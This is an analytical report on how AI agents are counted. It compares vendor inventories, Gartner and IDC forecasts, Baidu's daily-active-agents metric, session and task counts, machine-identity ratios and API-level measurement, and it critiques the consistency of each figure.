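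Salesforce's own publications also don't clearly separate the stages between building an agent and using it. They variously describe a figure of about two days as the time it takes to create an agent, the time from creating an agent to using it, and the time between a business receiving the software and starting to create an agent. Readers can't tell from this figure how many created agents are put into use, or how quickly.

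### Companies' counts of their own agents

The most detailed company count comes from Microsoft, which in March 2026 had "visibility into more than 500,000 agents" within the company. Those agents had produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees over the previous 28 days, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

Dividing 65,000 daily responses by 500,000 agents gives 0.13 responses per agent per day, or about one every eight days. Even if no agent responded more than once a day, 87% would have given no response on an average day. The real share was probably higher, since popular agents respond many times. The response figure may leave out agents that work in the background without replying to an employee, so some of the others could have been busy, but it still suggests that far fewer than 500,000 agents were in use on a typical day.

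Use of agents within Microsoft is also uneven. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks, had 58,000 active users by August. Cowork had become Microsoft's most widely used agent within weeks, but it counts as only one agent in an inventory of hundreds of thousands.

The clothing company Levi Strauss has a smaller and more selective inventory. Microsoft said on its July call that Levi Strauss was bringing more than 1,000 "domain-specific agents" onto one platform. "Domain-specific" suggests that each agent has a defined job, but the statement doesn't include how many were in service or how many people used them. Comparing 1,000 agents with 500,000 is of little help in judging which company gets more work from agents.

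### Gartner's forecast of 150,000 agents per company

The research and advisory firm Gartner expects inventories like Microsoft's to become common. In April 2026, it predicted that the average global Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents "in use" by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025 (Gartner, 2026). That is roughly a 10,000-fold increase in three years, or more than 20-fold a year.

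Gartner's announcement gives no method, no range and no explanation of "in use". The only stated basis for the 150,000 is in longform.social's *Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026), a repost of a news article. It describes the number as a ballpark figure from several surveys and other Gartner data, and quotes Max Goss, the Gartner analyst who presented the forecast, as saying that the firm has "some good numbers now on agent usage".

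Gartner's starting figure for 2025 looks oddly low. Fewer than 15 agents at each of 500 companies is fewer than 7,500 in total, yet Microsoft's customers created 3 million agents with two of its tools in the year to mid-2025. Smaller companies no doubt made many of those, but it is hard to believe that the world's 500 largest companies made only one in 400 of the total. Gartner's figure probably covers only agents that a company had formally put into service.

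If Gartner's figure of 150,000 for 2028 also includes agents that employees make for themselves, much of the predicted growth would come from a change in what is counted. Microsoft already had more than three times that number in March 2026, by a count that includes agents nobody uses. A company could reach Gartner's forecast by giving every employee a tool for making agents and never deleting them. Without a definition of "in use", it will be difficult to tell in 2028 whether the forecast was right.

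Company surveys don't easily supply the missing number either. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software, and 75% said they were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent or had already deployed one. A manager would be counted in that 75% whether their company had one pilot or 10,000 agents in service.

Gartner (2026) doesn't treat more agents as a sign of success. In July 2026, it predicted that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive.

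### How many people one deployed system serves

A survey of people who build agents gives a better idea of what a single inventory entry represents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on 306 valid survey responses, received from practitioners between July and October 2025, and 20 detailed case studies based on interviews. Fourteen of the case studies cover systems in production and six cover pilots.

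Of the 306 responses, 86 (about 28%) explicitly described a system in production or in a pilot. This figure cannot be used to estimate the share of all agents that reach users, because the researchers recruited through a summit on agents, a meetup on agents in production, an online course and professional networks. The sample therefore includes both people with working systems and people who were still learning. Every question was also optional, so some of the other 220 respondents may not have reported a stage.

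Among the deployed systems, 43% served hundreds of users, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. If 43 systems had 500 daily users each, they would serve 21,500 people in total. One system with a million daily users would serve about 46 times as many but count as only one deployment.

The spread partly reflects who the users are. The main users were employees of the organisation running the system for 52% of systems, and outside customers for 40%. The interviewed teams often released an agent to their own colleagues first, because mistakes there do less harm. If a team later opens its agent to the public, the number of users could rise from 300 to 300,000 while the number of deployments stays the same.

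Pan and colleagues count systems, so their figures may not match a vendor's count of agents. For example, Salesforce says Siemens uses two Agentforce agents to handle potential customers. One keeps in touch with them, and the other collects missing information and passes each case to the right salesperson. Salesforce would count two activated agents, but an engineer filling in the survey might well describe one system.

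The case studies are also concentrated in the Americas, and companies willing to discuss their systems may differ from those that refused. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates of how common something is among all agents. The range in the number of users is more dependable, because a few systems of each size are enough to show that deployments can differ by a factor of several thousand.

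### What the total is good for

The figures from Microsoft and Pan and colleagues support two objections to counting what companies have built. Abandoned trials and copied templates make the count too high, and a heavily used agent adds only one to it. Suppose the bug-fixing firm holds a training day at which 60 employees each make an agent from the same template, and three still use theirs a month later. The inventory goes from 1 to 61, but the firm uses only four agents, and the original probably still does nearly all the work.

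Cancelled projects can have the same effect. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, according to Duprey. Cancelling a project doesn't delete its definitions, so the number of listed agents could keep rising even as companies abandon many of them. Microsoft's registry map for administrators allows for unused agents, with one filter for inactive agents and another for agents with no sessions.

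The companies that publish the largest totals also have a commercial interest in large totals. Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, so a customer with 10,000 users pays $150,000 a month whether it has 100 agents or 100,000, but a larger count makes the product seem more necessary. Microsoft is also adding usage charges to its per-user charges, and investors may take a growing registry as a sign of future revenue. Microsoft sponsored the IDC study behind a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* (2025). Salesforce sells the platform whose growth it measures. Gartner presented its forecast with six steps for controlling "agent sprawl", and it sells more detailed advice on the subject.

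The figures may still be accurate, and Microsoft presumably does have more than 50 million entries in its registry. The incentives mostly affect which number a company chooses to announce, and a registry total is large and unlikely to fall unless somebody cleans up the registry.

Defenders of inventories can reply that inventories were never meant to measure the volume of work. An agent that nobody has used in months may still have permission to read payroll records, and an attacker or a careless colleague could still start it. Someone responsible for security would want it on the list because everyone else has forgotten it. According to Redmond Channel Partner, Microsoft's administrators use the registry to find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. A count of only busy agents would leave out most of these.

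This is a good reason to keep the list, but not to advertise how many agents are on it. Gartner advises companies to retire redundant agents, so a well-run inventory might shrink while the company gets more work out of its agents. The total could also rise because administrators found agents that already existed. Publishing the share of listed agents that have a current owner and a recent review would be more useful for accountability.

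An inventory can also miss the agents that most need an owner. An employee can run an agent such as OpenClaw on a laptop without telling anyone, and that agent may not be defined on any platform the company manages. Microsoft has added a page to Agent 365 that lists devices running OpenClaw, but this works only where the company's software can inspect the device. Gartner found that 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents. In the others, the official list may be most complete for the agents that cause the least trouble, because their owners were willing to build them on an approved platform.

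## The view that agents are what is active in a day: daily active agents, sessions and the global forecasts

A count of daily active agents includes an agent on a given day only if it did some work that day. This excludes agents that can remain in an inventory for months after anyone last used them. The measure is adapted from daily active users, which internet companies have long used to report audience size. Unlike a count of running instances, it counts an agent that works for five minutes in the morning as one full agent for that day, however fast the chips it runs on are.

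Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, proposed the metric at the company's developer conference on 13 May 2026. He said daily active agents (DAA) should replace token consumption as the key measure of success in AI, according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026). He made the case again in July in the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party.

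### Robin Li's case against counting tokens

Tokens are easy to count because AI companies bill for them. Li objects that they measure what a company spends on AI, not what it gets back. An agent that learns to do a job with half the tokens has become more useful, but a token count would show it doing half as much. Cheng quotes Li's alternative in *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI’s next value metric*, which is to count "the number of [AI] agents actively working and delivering results".

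Meta and Amazon ran internal leaderboards of token use, and employees gave models pointless tasks to climb them, as 山上 (2026) recounts in *Token 叙事退潮，DAA 重新定义 AI 价值标准*, a column on the Chinese site DoNews. Meta's employees used more than 70 trillion tokens in a month, worth nearly $1 billion, and the top user accounted for 281 billion of them. Both companies later dropped the leaderboards. Uber gave a coding agent to more than 5,000 engineers and spent its AI budget for the year in under four months. Its chief operating officer later said there was no significant direct link between the tokens used and the useful products that resulted.

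These cases are good evidence against using tokens as a target, but weaker evidence for DAA, because employees who wasted tokens to climb a leaderboard could also start extra agents to climb one that ranks agent use. The column is very favourable to Baidu, but 山上 still warns companies against replacing a token ranking with an agent ranking, since ten thousand agents are no use if most of their tasks fail.

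Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, defends DAA more cautiously. In Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026), he says it would be unreasonable for a boss to pay employees by how many tokens they used, and that DAA at least comes closer to measuring how much has been done. Zheng also points out that planning and booking a business trip can take 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as answering a simple question. Token counts therefore carry some information about work, because larger jobs usually need more tokens.

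Li also compares DAA with daily active users. In Cheng's version of the argument, a person may get less from chatting with an AI for an hour than from an agent that works alone for five minutes and finishes a complicated job. Counting users would miss that difference, but DAA would miss much of it too, because it counts the agent once whether the job was large or trivial.

In one of Baidu's own examples, the port of Qingdao used the company's agent Famou to make its terminal operating system 10.21% more efficient. Cheng presents this as the kind of value that DAA should capture, but the port would add the same number of agents to the count whether the improvement was 1% or 20%.

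### What IDC means by "active", and Baidu's part in the definition

IDC published a *DAA Research Report* on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Two days earlier, TMTPost's *李彦宏首提以“日活智能体数”衡量智能经济* (2026) had reported that Baidu and IDC would jointly release a DAA white paper there, and that it would settle a standard definition. Press accounts of the actual release credit the report to IDC and the metric to Li. Baidu was exhibiting several of its agent products at the same event, as 郑 (2026) describes in *从Token到DAA，百度重算Agent这笔账*.

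Baidu invented the metric, announced that it would jointly publish the document defining it, and sells products that the metric would count. It therefore had a clear interest in seeing a research firm adopt the metric. Baidu and IDC have not disclosed whether Baidu paid for IDC's work. Baidu's interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and IDC had already produced most of them before Li's speech.

The definition is loose. TMTPost's summary of the report describes DAA as concerned with how many agents each day really enter business processes, complete tasks and create value. 山上 lists six dimensions that IDC gives it: number of active agents, task execution, delivery of results, effective tokens, co-operation with people, and governance and risk. IDC treats the number of agents as only a starting point, to be read alongside measures such as the share of tasks completed and how often a person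 has to take over.

Neither account gives a threshold for activity. A company reporting its DAA would have to decide whether one task a day is enough, whether a failed task counts, who judges whether an agent created value, and what counts as one agent. If 500 companies use the same assistant inside their accounting software, that could be one active agent, 500, or one for each employee who opened it. This choice could change the world total more than any activity threshold, because agents built into existing software were the largest category at the start of 2026, according to IDC's Chinese branch.

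IDC put the number of tasks that agents carried out in 2025 at 44 billion, or about 4.2 a day for each of its 28.6 million agents. An instance usually starts for one task and ends with it, so IDC is probably counting something longer-lasting, such as a definition or a deployment.

### How the forecasts changed between releases

The best-known forecast in the series, and the hardest to trace, is that there will be more than 1.3 billion deployed agents by 2028. Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025) attributes it to IDC. Windows Central reported that Microsoft paid for the study, but Lantern Studios, a consultancy that works with Microsoft's products, doesn't mention this. Most sources that cite the forecast also name IDC but not Microsoft.

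In December 2025 IDC introduced the Agent Economics Adoption and Delivery Model. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) used it to project more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. The later releases appear to come from the same model or a similar one. The table's figures for 2025 and 2026 are estimates, and the rest are forecasts.

| Released | Area | Number of agents | Description |
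|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, sponsored by Microsoft | World | 1.3 billion in 2028 | deployed |
| December 2025 | World | over 1 billion in 2029 | "actively deployed" |
| Early 2026 | World | 28.6 million in 2025, 2.216 billion in 2030 | active, in businesses |
| March 2026 | China | over 350 million in 2031 | active, in businesses |
| July 2026 | World | 28.6 million in 2025, 79.4 million in 2026, 2.216 billion in 2030 | daily active |
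| September 2026 | China | 4.95 million in 2026, 197 million in 2030 | active |

The forecasts in the first two rows are inconsistent. If the number of agents grows at a steady rate between IDC's figures for 2026 and 2029, it reaches roughly 450 million in 2028, about a third of the 1.3 billion in the sponsored forecast. Treating the two forecasts as one trend would therefore show the number of agents falling between 2028 and 2029. The change from "deployed" to "actively deployed" could explain the difference, since a count of deployed agents would include idle ones. IDC may also have revised its estimate.

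From December onwards the global figures hardly change. Forty times 28.6 million is 1.14 billion, which fits "over 1 billion". The July report's figures for 2025 and 2030 are identical to those IDC published at the start of the year, months before Li proposed DAA. They therefore can't come from a new definition agreed with Baidu, unless that definition happened to give exactly the old totals. The July report mainly added the name and the six dimensions. The name had some basis, because a slide in the December release already described the billion as active agents per day.

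The September figures come from a report on China's AI computing capacity, which TechNode summarised in *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). The report also repeats IDC's global numbers, so the Chinese ones probably come from IDC too. Based on both sets of figures, China had about 6% of the world's active agents in 2026 and will have about 9% in 2030.

TechNode writes that China "had" 4.95 million active agents in 2026, but the figure is probably the output of a model that IDC was already using that March rather than a measurement. Dou's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* says that IDC forecast in March that the number of agents would grow by more than 135% a year, to over 350 million in 2031. Five years of 135% growth from 4.95 million gives 355 million, which suggests that IDC already had the 2026 figure when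 only two months of the year had passed.

Figures from two companies allow a rough check on these totals. Li said on 12 November that Baidu itself had 37,000 daily active agents, according to Yicai's *李彦宏：百度内部DAA一年内增至3.7万，涨了6倍多* (2026). That would be one in every 134 active agents in China, a large share for one company, though Baidu uses agents unusually heavily and may count them more generously than IDC does. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company might be running about 20 million agents internally, as 山上 reports. If all of them worked every day, Microsoft alone would account for a quarter of IDC's world total for 2026. Either most of Microsoft's agents are idle on a given day, or Microsoft and IDC count different things, or IDC's total is too low.

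IDC's public releases don't settle which, because they give no ranges and don't explain how the model arrives at its starting number. The scope is fairly clear, since IDC divides business agents into four types: those built into existing software, those that employees configure without writing code, standalone products, and agents developed to order. A hobbyist's agent would fall outside all four, which is a problem for 山上, whose main example of what DAA measures is a 70-year-old wildlife photographer with a Baidu agent that sorts more than 100 terabytes of video.

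It may also explain part of the gap between IDC's forecast of 2.216 billion and that of Li, who predicted in May that daily active agents could one day exceed 10 billion. 山上 presents IDC's forecast as echoing Li's, but IDC's figure is less than a quarter of Li's, and Li gave no date.

### Does IDC mean tokens or calls?

Two other numbers in IDC's December release can be used to check the forecast. IDC expects the agents of 2029 to carry out 217 billion actions and consume 3.7 trillion tokens or calls (3.7 "TeraTokens/Calls") a day. For a billion agents, that is 217 actions and 3,700 tokens or calls per agent per day, or about 17 tokens or calls per action.

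A call is far larger than a token. It is one request to a model, and a request from a coding agent averages about 27,000 tokens in Artificial Analysis's benchmark. Seventeen calls per action would be normal for an agent that works in a loop. Seventeen tokens per action would be about 13 words for everything the model reads and writes.

A token total of that size would also be far below what AI companies already process. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 32 trillion a day. That is more than eight times IDC's figure for all the world's business agents in 2029. Google's total includes chats and other uses that don't involve agents, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to believe that a billion busy agents would use so few tokens. IDC also expects China alone to use 40 quadrillion tokens in 2026, according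 to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). That is about 110 trillion a day, 30 times its 2029 figure for the world's business agents.

IDC's labels suggest that it means tokens, although the evidence above suggests calls. *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a set of slides by an IDC vice president, Perilli (2026), labels the 3.7 trillion "Tokens/day", but a footnote on later slides defines a TeraToken as a trillion "tokens/calls". A third IDC text, *China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026), helps to explain the odd wording. It forecasts 40,000 trillion "Token calls" for China in 2026, the same figure that CnTechPost reports as 40 quadrillion tokens. IDC therefore uses "token calls" to mean tokens used, at least in that text, and the slash in "tokens/calls" probably doesn't indicate a separate unit.

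The most likely answer is that IDC means tokens and that the number is wrong. The annual figures from IDC's Chinese branch support this. They use "PetaTokens", or quadrillions of tokens, and give 0.0005 for 2025 and 152,667 for 2030. The table combines them with the December release:

| Year | Active agents | Tasks per agent per day | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 28.6 million | 4.2 | 11 |
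| 2029 | about 1 billion | 217 | 17 |
| 2030 | 2.216 billion | 513 | 368,000 |

The first two columns of numbers rise fairly smoothly. The last one barely moves for four years and then increases more than 20,000-fold in a single year. Eleven tokens per task in 2025 would put the whole year's consumption at 500 billion tokens, which Google's models processed in about 23 minutes that July. The final figure, 368,000, is believable for a long task. IDC's growth rate for tokens, 3,418% a year, is also inconsistent with its totals, because reaching 152,667 in 2030 at that rate would require a starting figure of about 0.0028, more than five times the published one.

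IDC's cost forecast also suggests that its token figure may be too low. It expects the tokens for 2029 to cost more than $68 billion a year, or about $50 per million. Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and prices have been falling quickly since. If IDC's figure is too low by a factor of a thousand, and the true figure is 3.7 quadrillion tokens a day, an action would take about 17,000 tokens and a million tokens would cost 5 cents, both of which are reasonable. This is only a guess, and it still leaves an implausible jump between 2029 and 2030.

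The errors remove the most useful way of checking the agent counts. They also suggest that nobody compared the token forecast with the tokens that companies were already reporting. The agent counts could still be right, since IDC could have calculated them separately.

### Where the forecast of trillions of agents comes from

A much larger forecast, made on a simpler basis, comes from *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025), which projects 2 to 5 trillion AI agents by 2036, up from 50 to 100 billion in 2026. The researchers, from the chip company AMD, the network company Ericsson and other institutions, wanted to estimate how much traffic the internet would have to carry.

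Their method is to multiply the number of connected devices by a number of agents per device. They start with 25 billion devices in 2026 and let them grow by 5% a year, which gives about 41 billion in 2036. The number of agents per device follows a formula:

agents per device = 2 × 50^(t/10)

Here t is the number of years after 2026. The formula gives 2 agents per device in 2026 and 100 in 2036, so the total rises from 50 billion to about 4.1 trillion. Nearly all of the growth comes from the assumption that each device will have 50 times as many agents. If the number per device stayed at 2, the forecast for 2036 would be about 81 billion.

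Refai-Ahmed and colleagues also try two models in which growth slows as it approaches a limit, but they set the limit themselves, at 5 trillion agents. With a starting value of 50 billion, their logistic (S-shaped) curve reaches about 1.8 trillion in 2036, slightly below their stated range. Their other curve, a Gompertz curve, starts far too low. As they describe the formula, it gives 5 trillion × e^(−100) agents in 2026, which is far less than one.

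The sources behind the agents-per-device figures give them little support. For the growth in agents, the paper cites a report on connected devices, an article on how businesses implement AI, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes a model and its test results. The comparison with historical data covers 2015 to 2023, when there were few agents of this kind.

The definition is also broad enough to include chatbots, programs embedded in devices and "microservices", the small programs that each do one job inside a larger application. Many of these contain no language model and never choose a tool. This breadth is probably the main reason the estimate for 2026 is 630 to 1,260 times IDC's. A few trillion may be a reasonable forecast for small pieces of software that send data over a network, but it shouldn't appear in the same chart as IDC's billions.

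### Sessions as the unit

A company that hosts other people's agents may not know what its customers count as one agent, but it can record when each piece of work, or session, begins and ends. Sessions are therefore a natural unit of daily activity, and Little's law makes it easy to convert them into the number of agents running at once. If a platform handles a million sessions a day and each lasts 15 of the day's 1,440 minutes, then 1,000,000 × 15 ÷ 1,440, or about 10,400, are running at once on average.

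A million sessions could come from one popular customer-service agent or from a million agents that each worked once, so the number of sessions doesn't determine the number of daily active agents. A job that runs from Monday to Wednesday is one session, but its agent counts as active on all three days.

Session counts depend heavily on the timeout, the period of inactivity after which the software closes a session. Suppose an engineer gives an agent five jobs, at 9:00, 9:20, 10:30, 13:00 and 16:45, and each takes five minutes. A platform with a 10-minute timeout records these 25 minutes of work as five sessions. A 30-minute timeout gives four, because the first two jobs fall into one session. A two-hour timeout gives three, and a four-hour timeout gives one.

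The timeout also affects the conversion to running agents. Under the four-hour rule, the engineer's single session lasts from 9:00 until at least 16:50, although the agent is idle for most of that time. A platform that publishes session counts should therefore publish its timeout and say whether the average session length includes idle time.

Session counts also depend on how a platform logs sub-agents. Suppose each of the million 15-minute sessions starts five sub-agents that run for five minutes each. If the platform logs every sub-agent as a separate session, it has 6 million sessions a day. If it treats them as part of the main session, it still has 1 million, but the figure of 10,400 running at once leaves out an average of 17,400 sub-agents. The first count is six times the second, although customers received the same service.

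Despite these problems, sessions follow the demand for work more closely than DAA does. A business that gets twice as many requests will normally have about twice as many sessions, but its number of active agents may not change.

### Counting the work instead of the workers

Salesforce's Agentic Work Units count completed tasks rather than agents, so an agent adds many units to the total when it is busy and none when it is idle.

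IDC's forecast is a strong reason to prefer this kind of count. IDC expects the number of active agents to rise 77-fold between 2025 and 2030, and the number of tasks they perform each year to rise more than 9,000-fold, from 44 billion to 415 trillion. If the forecast is even roughly right, most of the growth will come from each agent doing more, which DAA does not measure.

The figures that Li gave in November also show tasks growing faster than agents, though by a smaller margin. Baidu's average DAA rose 7.4-fold in a year, from 5,000 to 37,000, while the "effective tasks" that its agents completed rose about 12-fold, from 84,000 a week to more than 1 million, according to Yicai. Daily tasks per active agent therefore rose by about 60%, from about 2.4 to 3.9. IDC's forecast implies that this ratio will grow 2.6-fold every year until 2030. Baidu is only one company, but its ratio has so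 far grown much more slowly than that.

Tasks are also hard to count because it isn't always clear where one ends and the next begins. To handle a refund, an agent might look up the order, check the rules, send the money and write to the customer, which could be one task or four. A vendor that counted each refund as four tasks instead of one would quadruple its count without doing any more work. Tasks also vary in size. An agent that answers 200 questions about opening hours completes more tasks than an agent that spends the day repairing a billing system.

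Li's DAA and Salesforce's units have similar weaknesses but are useful for different purposes. The number of active agents helps a company decide how many it must supervise. The number of completed tasks is more useful for judging whether the agents are worth their cost, preferably along with the share of tasks that a person had to redo.

### Splitting one agent into ten

The bug-fixing firm had a DAA of one because a single agent handled all 40 of the day's reports. Suppose the firm splits that agent into ten specialised agents, each handling one step, such as reading the report, searching the code or writing the repair. If all ten work every day, the firm's DAA rises to ten even though it still fixes 40 bugs a day.

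A firm could raise its count of daily active agents (DAA) without cheating, because developers split agents for good reasons, such as keeping instructions short or limiting each agent's permissions. Developers merge the agents again when better models make the division unnecessary, so an improvement in models could reduce a company's DAA even while its agents did more work than ever. The effect on the global total could be large, since IDC expects agents that employees configure for themselves to become the most numerous kind by 2030. Their number will depend partly on whether employees prefer one general assistant or a separate agent for each task.

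Li's best reply would be that a proper DAA count wouldn't include all ten agents. Cheng describes the metric as the number of agents that complete "end-to-end task loops", and an agent that only searches the code and passes its findings to the next agent hasn't completed one. Only the finished repair reaches an engineer. A strict version of this rule would count the chain of ten as one active agent and would also exclude sub-agents.

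This works for a chain but not for copies. The firm could instead make ten copies of the original agent and send each one four of the 40 reports. Every copy would deliver complete repairs, so all ten would qualify. The firm might have a good reason to do this, such as giving each product team its own agent. To exclude the copies, the definition would also need a rule for when two agents with the same instructions count as one, and neither Li nor the published accounts of IDC's report provide such a rule.

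Counts of daily active users never had this problem to the same extent, because a person is a natural unit and agents have no equivalent. Some people open second accounts, but one person can't become ten overnight, and each has only 24 hours in a day.

Defenders of DAA can still say that its trend is informative if a company keeps its counting rules fixed and also publishes completed tasks. At Baidu, for example, tasks rose faster than agents. If Baidu had only split its existing agents into smaller ones, DAA would have risen while tasks stayed about the same. Splitting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the growth, unless Baidu also started counting smaller tasks. The world total can't be checked this way, because IDC adds up agents from thousands of companies that each decide for themselves what counts as one agent.

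## The view that agents are identities: credentials, accounts and API callers

Many security professionals would count agents by the machine identities, or accounts, that agents use to log in to systems. An agent that reads payroll records or changes code needs a credential, such as a password, key or certificate, to prove its identity, and the payroll system or code store normally records each login. Companies can therefore look up which accounts logged in even if they disagree about what one agent is.

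Security teams also handle incidents account by account. An attacker who takes over an agent gains whatever access its account has, however many copies are running, and the team stops the attack by disabling the account or cancelling its keys. An agent with no access can do little harm, however busy it is. Login records also cover agents from every platform, while a vendor's inventory may not. An engineer who writes an agent from scratch may never enter it in a registry, but the agent still needs an account to open a payroll system.

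Microsoft compares giving an agent an identity to stamping an identification number on a new car. The comparison works for ownership but not for counting, because each number identifies one car, whereas a hundred instances can use one account at the same time.

### Counting agents from login records

Suppose a firm's identity system lists 2,000 machine identities, most of them for ordinary programs such as backups and web servers. To find the ones that belong to agents, the firm counts the 60 that carry a label for agents, then asks each department and finds 15 unlabelled accounts that agents also use, for a total of 75. Login records show that agents used 50 of the 75 in the past 30 days, so the firm can report 50 active agent identities.

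Agents' accounts are hard to identify. According to *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, businesses are adding AI to service accounts they have relied on for years. When an agent starts using one of these accounts, the business's list of accounts doesn't change. An agent that works under an employee's login adds no machine identity.

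Some identity systems now have a separate type of entry for agents. One is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a generally available addition to the service that many companies use to manage logins. Each entry represents the primary account that an AI agent uses to log in, according to Microsoft's documentation. Developers create the entries from a blueprint, a template that sets permissions for a class of agents. Microsoft attaches the credentials to the blueprint, and each agent uses them to request an access token, a temporary pass for its task.

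Some systems accept only ordinary user accounts, so an agent can have one as a second account, paired with its first. If a firm's blueprint has one credential and 12 agents, and four of the agents have a second account, the firm has 12 agent identities and 16 accounts. By Microsoft's definition, it has 12 agents.

Finding out which of the 12 were active takes more work. Programs reach a company's mail, files and other data through Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft, Graph's activity logs record an agent's first account as an application and its second as a user. Someone who read only those logs would find 12 applications and four users, none labeled as agents. An administrator has to match the logs against separate login records to tell which entries are agents.

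### A hundred agents on one key

Even a perfect list of agents' credentials can be far from the number of agents running, and the error can go in either direction:

| Arrangement | Instances | Credentials used |
|---|---|---|
| All instances share one key | 100 | 1 |
| Each instance has its own key | 100 | 100 |
| One instance gets a fresh credential for each of its 40 steps | 1 | 40 |
| Each instance gets a fresh credential for each of its 40 steps | 100 | 4,000 |

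Good security practice tends to increase the number of credentials per agent. Palo Alto Networks advises companies to give an agent access only for a specific task and revoke it afterwards. Respondents to its survey said they managed only 39% of privileged access this way or without permanent access rights. If companies issued new credentials for each task to cover the other 61%, the number of credentials would rise steeply even if no one started another agent.

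Entra's entries make it possible to count long-lived identities. This avoids most of the inflation, because an agent can request any number of tokens under one identity. It does not solve the problem in the first row of the table, because 100 instances can share an identity just as they can share a key.

For security, 100 instances that share one key are one thing to defend, because an attacker who steals the key can do what any of them can do, and cancelling it stops them all. Treating them as one is less useful when a company needs to find out which instance deleted a customer's files. Palo Alto Networks also wants companies to know which agent did what, and for which user. Companies can't get that from a shared key, so a firm that follows both pieces of advice will end up with more identities for the same agents.

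### 109 machine identities for every human

Palo Alto Networks reports an average of 109 machine identities for every human one. The figure comes from a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries and territories, which the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted in March and April 2026. A year earlier, CyberArk (2025) reported a ratio of 82 to 1 from a survey of 2,600 security leaders. Both ratios are self-reported and may differ from counts taken from the companies' systems.

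The 2026 report's machine identities include AI agents as well as service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens and workload identities (accounts for programs that run in the cloud). A certificate that lets a web server prove its address doesn't carry out tasks, so the ratio doesn't mean there are 109 agents per employee.

Palo Alto Networks says that 79 of the 109 identities per person are AI agent identities, which would make agents the majority. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figure of 82 identities of all kinds per person. If 79 are agents, only 30 are left for everything else, so unless companies got rid of a large number of ordinary accounts, keys and certificates, more than 50 of the 82 must already have been agents.

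The number also looks too high next to the vendors' inventories. At 79 agents per person, the 50 million agents in Microsoft's registry would cover only about 630,000 people, or at most about 60 people at each of the tens of thousands of companies that use it. IDC's estimate of 79.4 million active agents worldwide in 2026 would cover about a million people. The ratio does fit Satya Nadella's remark that Microsoft might be running 20 million agents internally, which would be 79 each for about 250,000 people, close to the size of Microsoft's workforce. But Microsoft's inventory had only about 500,000 agents in March.

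Most machine identities are probably still not AI agents. Respondents may have reached 79 by defining "agent" loosely, since the survey covers "conversational" and "generative" agents as well as autonomous ones, and some of these agents only summarise meetings. Respondents could also easily reach 79 by counting the tokens issued to agents, as the last row of the table above suggests.

Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents were guessing. They expected AI agents to increase by 85% over the next 12 months and human identities by 56%. Few companies hire fast enough to grow their staff by 56% in a year. If respondents meant employees' accounts instead of employees, the ratio's denominator isn't a number of people either.

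About 86% of the respondents were executives or senior managers, who may not know what is in the login system. On another question, 54% of top executives said their company was completely effective at limiting access to what each identity needs, but 61% of the practitioners who do the work disagreed.

Two vendors could study the same companies and publish different ratios of machine identities to people. A program with one account, two keys, a certificate and a token counts as one machine identity if a vendor counts only accounts, but as five if it counts everything. The averaging method also changes the ratio. If one firm has 10 people and 2,000 machine identities (200 to 1) and another has 1,000 people and 18,000 machine identities (18 to 1), the average of the two ratios is 109, but dividing all the identities by all the people gives about 20.

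For a security team, the ratio may matter less than what the identities can access. Respondents said that on average 40% of their AI agents had access to the organisation's data. Even if the figure of 79 agents per person is correct, only about 32 of them would have that access.

### What a model's vendor can see

A company that sells access to a model sees API keys and every request made with them, but not its customers' internal accounts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. Two requests a second apart on the same key could come from one agent taking two steps or from two unrelated agents.

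Anthropic studied individual tool calls instead, in a random sample of 998,481. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, but the share of agents doing that work may differ because, as Anthropic notes, agents that make more calls are more likely to be sampled. An agent that makes 200 edits to a program is 50 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that books a restaurant table in four calls.

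Anthropic can link the requests made by Claude Code, its own coding agent, and follow a piece of work from start to finish. It has difficulty doing this for its customers' software, mostly because it doesn't know how that software is built. If customers attached a session ID to every request, Anthropic could count sessions across all of them, though it would have to trust that they all used the ID in the same way.

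### How OpenRouter separates agents from people

The routing service OpenRouter tries to tell agents from people by how they behave. Every month it classes each API key as agentic, human or mixed. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists some of the signals: how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly one request follows another. A key that sends a request every two seconds all night, nearly always with a tool call, probably belongs to an agent. OpenRouter uses seven signals in all but hasn't published their weights, according to *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), so outsiders can't reproduce the classification.

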